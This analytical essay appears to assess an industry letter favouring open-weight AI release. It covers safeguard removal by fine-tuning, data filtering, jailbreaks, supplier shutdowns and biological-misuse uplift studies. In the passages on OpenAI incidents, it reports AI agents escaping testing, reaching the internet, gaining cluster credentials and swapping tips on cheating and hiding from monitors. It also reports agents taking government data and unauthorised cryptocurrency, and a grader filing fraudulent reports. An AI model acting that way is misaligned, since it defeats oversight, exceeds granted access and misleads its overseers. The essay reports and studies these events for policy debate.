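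Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes such access as a stage before release. The company publishes open models and also sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models without holding the weights. It says such access provides most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still watch for misuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the technical point is sound, and many fine-tuning experiments can be done this way.

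Nobody has yet designed a research interface that is secure and also permits every useful experiment, because some internal measurements a researcher might request could be enough to reconstruct the weights. The developer also decides who gets access, and has little reason to admit its harshest critics. Other scientists cannot repeat the work unless the developer admits them too.

The last problem may be the most serious, because important findings sometimes come from people no developer would have thought to invite. Thinking Machines itself writes that researchers could not have understood how shallow models' refusals are without studying open weights directly. Under vetted access, those researchers would have had to ask a company for permission to break its own safeguards. An outside body could decide instead, but someone would have to set it up and give it the power to overrule developers.

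Publishing the weights avoids these problems but also gives attackers permanent access to them. It doesn't make research free, either. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines the economics of finding software flaws with AI, observes that open weights replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and maintenance. A university department that cannot afford the 64 accelerators recommended for Kimi K3 might learn more from a good research interface than from downloading the weights.

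The choice is easier for smaller models. The experiments described here used models with about 270 million to 70 billion parameters, all far from the frontier, and most of these experiments could still be done under a rule that restricted only the most capable models. The signatories' research argument therefore strongly supports open weights in general, but it supports publishing the weights of frontier models much less.

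Some faults may appear only in very capable models, and results from small models may not apply to them. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Giving vetted researchers access to closed models could also support much of that research, but only if developers were required to include researchers they would rather keep out.

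## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

The signatories expect a broad community to "develop safeguards" for open models. In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei does not accept that open weights necessarily make this easier. The two sides may partly mean different things by "safeguards". A hospital that runs an open model can build a filter to stop it giving patients dangerous advice, and other hospitals can copy and improve that filter. A safeguard against misuse is harder to build, because it has to work against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguard.

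### Around the model and inside it

The filters, monitoring and account bans around a closed model depend on controlling access to it. AISI points out that such measures "cannot be universally applied" once the weights are public. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but an attacker will leave it switched off. Tse and colleagues still see some value in publishing one, because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives honest companies something to build on.

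Other safeguards are inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards too, but can undo them by training the model further.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less work than teaching it a dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact and only hides them behind a thin "wrapper", which a little more training removes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between what a model will do with safeguards and what it can do without them, and found that the difference grows with the model's size.

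### How little it takes to undo them

OpenAI trained its own open model, gpt-oss, to comply with unsafe requests, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its abilities on general benchmarks.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions that other researchers had hardened. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to each model and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The tampered model also had to keep at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a model that has lost its abilities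 is little use to an attacker.

All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. One hardening method left the average score under malicious tampering unchanged at 0.85. Another lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a company can damage them by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

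Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One defence lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model against a deliberately weakened attack, so defences may stop low-effort attacks. Larger models were no safer. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after training on just 64 examples. The study doesn't cover models the size of Kimi K3, which is 40 times larger.

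"Unlearning" has done no better. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Researchers who invent a defence also tend to overestimate how much training it can withstand. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (a step is one small update to the weights). When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

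### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or about 8% of the main training set. A looser version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless.

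The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on one form of a test of hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also left the filtered models without the hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid the other safeguards.

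This is the most durable safeguard anyone has demonstrated for open weights, but its durability is still low because the tenfold improvement started from a very low baseline. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these 10,000-step attacks cost about $50 in rented computing.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data could be the real obstacle. The research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

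Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested what happens when the data is easy to get. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text, left out proteins from viruses, and then fine-tuned the models on what they had left out. This restored almost all the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. That model needed three to six times as much computing as one about a fifth of its size, so the barrier grows with model size, but from a very low level.

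An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory and anyone could answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

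O'Brien and colleagues reply that when information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is true of simple facts, but someone who finds a technical paper may still be unable to use it, and a capable model could explain how the paper applies to a particular problem.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Hacking is a difficult case because it draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers want models to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that filtering may remove useful abilities along with harmful ones.

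Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the result shows how hard it is to filter out a skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still solved 81% of the company's tasks on exploiting real software flaws, against 33.3% for K3. This was only a partial test of filtering, though. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so removing material at that stage could not take away what the base had already learned.

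### Modular training

In his reply, Amodei mentions one promising way to make open models safer. It comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, most of whom work at the technology company AE Studio and two at Anthropic. Their aim is to collect each kind of sensitive knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. The method has four steps:

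1. Add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, a little-used programming language.
2. When the model trains on text about one of these subjects, always update that subject's module, but update the shared core only about half the time. Much of the specialist knowledge then ends up in the module.
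3. When the model trains on ordinary text, update the core, and occasionally switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.
4. After training, remove the modules that a particular group of users should not have.

A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish a copy without the cybersecurity and virology modules. It would have to train five models to offer five versions with different knowledge by filtering the training data. Roland and colleagues got five versions from a single training run, and these came close to the filtered models in both the knowledge they kept and the knowledge they lost.

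The method did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. To measure how much of a removed subject remained, Roland and colleagues compared each model's predictions of text on that subject with those of an ordinary model during training. The modular model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, and the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Much of the modular model's remaining ability probably reflects general knowledge of language. The result is a practical advantage because no developer can label all its training data perfectly.

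The results are still a long way from a safeguard for K3. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, about 1/560 of K3's size, although removal became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a more determined attacker would recover some of it. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they accept that a clean separation may be impossible when dangerous skills overlap with useful ones.

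### Closed models and hosting companies

Defenders of open weights can point out that users also get round the safeguards on closed models, with cleverly worded requests and, as Tse and colleagues note, through the fine-tuning services that some providers offer. But the provider of a closed model can respond after someone publishes a trick, whereas the developer of an open model can fix only the next version.

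Another good reply is that hosting companies can put safeguards back around an open model. Most K3 users will rent access from a host, which can filter and monitor their requests as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues regard hosts and the sites that distribute weights as the main places to control misuse after release.

Hosts could therefore protect the public from many casual users. But an attacker needs only one host that does not filter, and Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again. Strict filters would also recreate the problem Hugging Face had with closed models in July, and defenders would again need to run the model themselves, which attackers can also do if they can get the hardware.

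### Whether Kimi K3 is too big to misuse

The largest open models need expensive machines, so most attackers might be unable to run them. Running K3 normally requires holding all 2.8 trillion parameters in fast memory. The published 1.56-terabyte file is already compressed, using about 4.5 bits per parameter where an uncompressed model typically uses 16. Compressing K3 to 2 bits per parameter would shrink it to about 0.7 terabytes but would probably make it less reliable.

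The table shows the approximate cost of renting enough Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, at the $5 per chip per hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. It rounds K3's needs up to whole machines of eight chips.

| Model | Size of weights | Chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, with the number of chips Moonshot recommends | 1,560 GB | 64 | $320 |
| Kimi K3 as published, smallest workable set-up | 1,560 GB | 16 | $80 |
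| Kimi K3 squeezed to 2 bits | 700 GB | 8 | $40 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed as much as the published K3 | 180 GB | 2 | $10 |

These are estimates of memory, and the smaller set-ups would run slowly. Still, 16 chips would cost about $13,400 for a week, which would deter a teenager but not a criminal group that lives on ransoms. The group would also need someone who can run a model across two machines, a fairly common skill. Rental companies could check their customers more carefully, which might be a better barrier than the price.

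Altering K3 takes more computing power than running it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, although one of them could share an altered copy with everyone else. Attackers may not need to alter the weights. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards.

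GLM-5.3, in the last row of the table, weakens the hardware argument most. It is better at hacking than K3 and would fit on two rented chips. A model's large size delays misuse only until somebody publishes a smaller model with the same abilities, which took less than two months in this case.

### What the signatories would have to show

The letter's premise holds for a dangerous model only if an effective safeguard is already in the weights when the developer publishes them, because nobody can make an attacker install one later. This limits what a broad community can do. Outsiders did help develop the best safeguard available, since EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, led the filtering study with AISI. But only the company that trains a model can filter its training data, and it has to do so before the community sees the weights.

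The signatories would also need evidence from independent testers who have the money, skill and data of a serious attacker and are free to retrain the model and give it documents and tools. The safeguard would have to make restoring the dangerous ability about as hard as getting it some other way. It would have to do so in a model of the size and type being released, with a wide margin for better methods that attackers might discover later. None of the experiments described here comes close to meeting this standard for a frontier model.

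Even a safeguard that passed would protect people only if comparable open models had one too. According to Constantin, Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on exploiting software flaws. An attacker who wanted more than K3.1 Pro's 81% could download V4.1-Flash instead.

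## Whether relying on a few closed models is unsafe

Nvidia and its co-signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that having only a few of them creates "single points of failure". Events in 2025 and 2026 support the claims about misuse, hidden failure and dependence well, but only partly support the claim about theft. This evidence does not show that open models are safer, since they may have the same faults or worse ones.

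### Theft

There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of an outsider stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The best-known leak dates from early 2023, when Meta, one of the letter's first signatories, gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model. Within about a week, someone had posted them online.

In 2026, OpenAI's own models got past its security while trying to cheat on tests, which makes a theft easier to imagine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, from May, agents used an internal software-package server to leave each other notes and reach the internet. OpenAI finished rebuilding the server on 8 July, but agents got back onto the internet through it the same day. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster and had reached its cloud credentials. A capable foreign intelligence service might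 have got at least as far. OpenAI says the agents did not affect customer data or products. It has since isolated the weights of the research model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights generally.

Customer data is another target. Anthropic requires data from Fable 5's users to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, which gives an intruder more to steal. An organisation that runs its own model avoids that risk, but it has to secure its own machines and may do so less well than Anthropic.

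Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without anyone taking the weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote, in a post that TechRadar quoted, that covert distillation on an industrial scale can "cross the line into IP theft".

The risk of theft is an odd argument for publishing weights, since publication lets everyone do what a thief could. The signatories could fairly reply that theft is worse in one respect, because the thief has the model and defenders may not. But that supports better security and early access for defenders at least as much as it supports publication.

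### Misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, a coding tool that runs on Anthropic's closed models, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

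Safeguards have improved since then but still have gaps. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards were supposed to keep it from looking for. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no company can currently make a model completely resistant to such tricks. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The signatories are therefore right that a closed model can be misused.

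Anthropic did, however, close the spies' accounts and warn the organisations they had attacked. No developer could have cut off access for the state hackers whom TeamT5 found using open models. Misuse of open models is also harder to detect, so a longer list of incidents involving closed models would not show that criminals misuse closed models more.

### Failures that outsiders learn of late

The signatories' best-supported claim is that closed models can fail without outsiders knowing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things their developers had not authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

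In one case, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it, on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

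By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about rogue AI activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

Outsiders found one case because it happened in public. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The company confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report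 exposed another incident* reports that the company had not disclosed it because the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

Outsiders usually know only what the developers tell them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger number may partly reflect more thorough reporting.

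Investigators also need the companies' permission. When OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research after the July break-in, it limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. The computer scientist David Krueger told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". In October METR reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

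Open weights would have solved only a small part of this problem. These incidents happened inside a company during training and testing, and the model that did most of the damage in July was one OpenAI had never meant to release. Developers of open models also train and test in private before publishing. Publishing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in some of the incidents, would have let researchers look for the same tendencies in the finished model, but the government website's operators would not have learned from it that an agent had taken their data.

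OpenAI could investigate months later because it had kept its agents' logs, including their written reasoning, and could search them with better tools. A hospital that runs an open model can keep equally complete logs of its use, and may learn more about its own incidents than a closed provider would tell it. But nobody has the logs from every hospital, so a fault that appears once at each of 50 hospitals could take a long time to recognise.

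Compulsory incident reporting would address the secrecy more directly, without making anyone publish weights. According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst. Outside testing can help too. OpenAI says that the British AI Security Institute identified two events involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and others involving another laboratory's models, in a hacking test that was supposed to stay within simulated networks. The institute had special access to a closed model for this work.

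### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

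The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) called the order the most significant US government intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

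The government acted after learning of the bypass found at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had added a filter against the technique. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos on 26 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

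The Chinese developer Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* also reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders".

The Next Web argues that Anthropic made the same case as the letter in June, when it objected that the order restricted an ability that other models already offered. The parallel is partly right, because both are arguments about marginal risk, claiming that a restriction prevents little harm when similar models remain available. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling a service it controlled, and its objection does not imply that anyone should publish the weights.

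The shutdown did less damage than it might have, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few customers had probably come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models kept working, and so did OpenAI's. Losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much worse. This could still happen despite the settlement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models "whenever it sees fit".

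Customers can reduce this risk without open weights. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's analysis of the shutdown, concludes that "single sourcing is the issue, not US government oversight". It advises companies to list every process that depends on a single model, build software that can send work to another provider, and test the replacement beforehand. A company that had done this could have moved from Fable to GPT-5.5 on the evening of 12 June.

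A second American provider would help less if an order covered every American laboratory. Forrester therefore also recommends considering foreign providers and models that run locally. This is the best argument for open weights from the episode, particularly for customers outside the United States.

### Who can switch a model off

Anthropic could end access worldwide because the model was closed and every user depended on services the company controlled. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, most people would have been glad that it could. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

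Nobody could have done the same with a published model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

If a supplier can withdraw a model, its customers risk losing it. Whether that power is worth the risk depends on what the model can do. If a hospital uses a modest model to summarise patients' records, losing it could disrupt care, and there is little reason anyone would need to withdraw it in an emergency. The ability to withdraw a model matters much more when the model can carry out a complete cyberattack. The danger of depending on a supplier is therefore a good reason to publish models well below the frontier, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones.

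Downloading a model also gives less independence than it seems to, because a government can forbid businesses to use it. An American hospital would presumably obey even though its copy still worked. Anyone who rents an open model from a hosting company is exposed too, because the host can receive an order just as Anthropic did. Users are fully protected only if they have the weights and enough hardware to run them, and their government permits it.

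### Many products on a few models

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Separate copies of a model help with some breakdowns. Suppose 100 hospitals all use one closed service, which is down one day in 100. On that day, all 100 lose their AI. Now suppose each hospital runs its own copy of an open model and, because it has a smaller technical staff, is down five days in 100. On an average day, five hospitals are without AI, but if their breakdowns are independent, the chance that 20 or more are down on the same day is about one in ten million.

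With these invented figures, open weights cause five times as many failures in total but almost rule out a widespread one. A hospital that cared only about its own service would choose the closed model, but a health ministry might prefer the open one. When only a few hospitals fail, patients can go to others.

The calculation doesn't hold if the failures have a common cause. If a sentence hidden in a patient's file makes the model ignore its instructions, it will probably do so in all 100 copies of the model. The provider of a closed service could block the trick for everyone at once, but each hospital running the open model has to install a fix itself. Heartbleed was a failure of this kind, and Tse and colleagues warn of others in products built on the same few open models.

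Hospitals that fine-tune their copies differently might escape some shared flaws, but they could not rely on doing so. It is also hard to know how many products share a base model, since anyone can download one, alter it and sell it under another name. The download figures for gpt-oss-120b suggest the number could be large, though many downloads are probably repeats or experiments.

Automatic updates can also spread a faulty version quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, later one of the letter's first signatories, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though each ran its own copy of the software. Published weights do not update themselves, so new versions, whether faulty or improved, would spread more slowly.

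Open models also depend on central suppliers. Many developers download weights from Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained high-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters, though they apparently did not tamper with its public models. If an intruder had replaced a popular model with a sabotaged copy, thousands of organisations could have downloaded it before anyone noticed. Organisations that had downloaded the original before it was replaced would have been safe.

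The signatories' argument is a better case for using a variety of models than for open weights. A hospital with two unrelated models, at least one of them running on its own machines, would have some protection from both a shutdown and a shared flaw. Open weights make that arrangement easier. But using models from different companies may not be enough, because attacks can carry over from one model to another, and a model distilled from another company's product might inherit some of its weaknesses.

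## Biological misuse, which the letter does not mention

The letter's case for open weights as a defence depends on how people repair software. Someone who finds a flaw can write a patch within days and copy it to every affected machine at almost no cost. The signatories don't address whether the same reasoning holds for diseases, and Dario Amodei thinks it doesn't.

### Amodei's argument

In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei worries that biology will have "a strong attacker-defender asymmetry". His argument has four premises, the last of them unstated:

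1. A sufficiently capable model may be able to help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon.
2. The materials for this are widely available.
3. Defending against such a weapon takes years, even in the best case.
4. The same model would not speed up the defence nearly as much as the attack.
5. Publishing the weights of such a model would therefore help attackers more than defenders.

He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence for the third premise, and it also supports the fourth. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December, and at the end of 2021 only about half the world's people had received a full course. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took up nearly all that time, so a model that designed the vaccine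 in an hour would have saved a couple of days.

The third premise is weaker for defences put in place before an attack. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor for new diseases without knowing which virus is coming. The size of the asymmetry therefore depends partly on how well prepared the world is when a dangerous model appears.

The first premise is about what models can do, and researchers have tested it repeatedly.

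### What open models know

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Its researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology problems and on searching the web for answers. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, also without refusals, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

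The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the altered gpt-oss to be below the threshold too.

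The altered model was generally stronger than the other open models, but on most tests one of them already scored at or near the level of OpenAI's released version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public. Even this may be an overestimate, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training.

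By November 2026 open models were well ahead of human experts on written tests of practical biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, one of the letter's first signatories, compares 13 of these models, including its own Beam.

| Test | Expert score | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Hard research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
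| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 60% |

The experts' scores look low partly because three of the four tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test.

Reflection concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons risk was immaterial compared with other open models. This is probably right, though the developers of most of the other 12 models could conclude the same about their own.

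High scores on such tests are also becoming less informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions no longer help show what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, asks in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) how far such measurements are from an estimate of that risk.

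### What people can do with the help

Sceptics reply that people are stopped from making biological weapons by a lack of practical laboratory skill and judgement, which a chatbot cannot supply, rather than by a lack of information.

The best evidence for this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, where they used a harmless virus to work on tasks that together resemble virus production. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best closed models of the time, with the safety filters off.

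Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%. The AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was even less able to detect rare successes. If AI made the difference for one novice in 1,000, a group of 77 would include such a person only about 7% of the time. A government worried about a pandemic could not ignore an effect that small if thousands of people might try to cause one.

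A later analysis also weakens the claim that manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing any laboratory work. The original trial recorded 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41%.

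The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice might not have been enough, since some of the people who chose wrongly could have failed in the laboratory anyway. But the trial is now poor evidence about models like K3, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

AI helped novices much more on computer-based tasks, where manual skill doesn't matter. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog post, points out that overall accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%. The participants were not getting the most out of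 the models, which often scored higher on their own.

Writing a workable attack plan is harder than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest studies of whether a model helps people write such plans. In the study, 527 people with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unreleased model at Amazon and others using only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used the model. The model gave no material help in biology, where the results were the least worrying of the four fields.

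The study's definition of "material" was demanding, however, because an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale. If the model had raised the experts' estimate of the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 3%, that increase would not have counted as material, although the expected number of deaths might have tripled.

Only Reflection's trial tested open models, and it had just twenty participants. None had scientific training, and they had five hours to plan how to recreate a past pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The many zeros are reassuring, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model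 helped. Reflection treats the high scorer as an outlier that makes the averages unreliable. That is statistically correct, but biological risk assessors should look for the rare user who gets much further than everyone else.

All these studies concern people with little or no training, and trained people may gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that scientists could use AI to work in a neighbouring field they don't know well. Far fewer people have this training, but they already have some of the manual skill that the novices lacked.

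### Materials and DNA orders

An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and the evidence on Amodei's second premise is limited. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial did not test how hard it is to obtain one. Gupta and colleagues gave their biology planners an imaginary budget of $7,500. The experts judged that the AI-assisted plans would probably fail. Two panels estimated the chance of mass casualties, and the lower of their averages was 2.6%.

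Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will probably have to order DNA. Companies that make it can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and the check works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. This is the sceptics' strongest reply because it doesn't depend on models staying bad at biology.

But a check only helps if the attacker cannot find a seller who skips it, and models may help people get past it. In one of Reflection's tests, models tried to disguise dangerous sequences from screening software running on the same computer. The best open model averaged 46% of the available score. Nobody ordered any DNA, and other AI models graded the attempts, so the result doesn't show that a real company would have been fooled. It does suggest that sellers will have to keep improving their checks as models improve.

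Open and closed models also now respond differently to this kind of request. Beam never refused the task. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that every version of OpenAI's closed model with its full safeguards refused the request in a similar test. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused every time.

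The gap used to be smaller. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used closed models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. A company that published weights then could argue that its model added little to what people could already get from closed models. That argument gets weaker as closed models become harder to misuse in biology, even if the open model hasn't changed.

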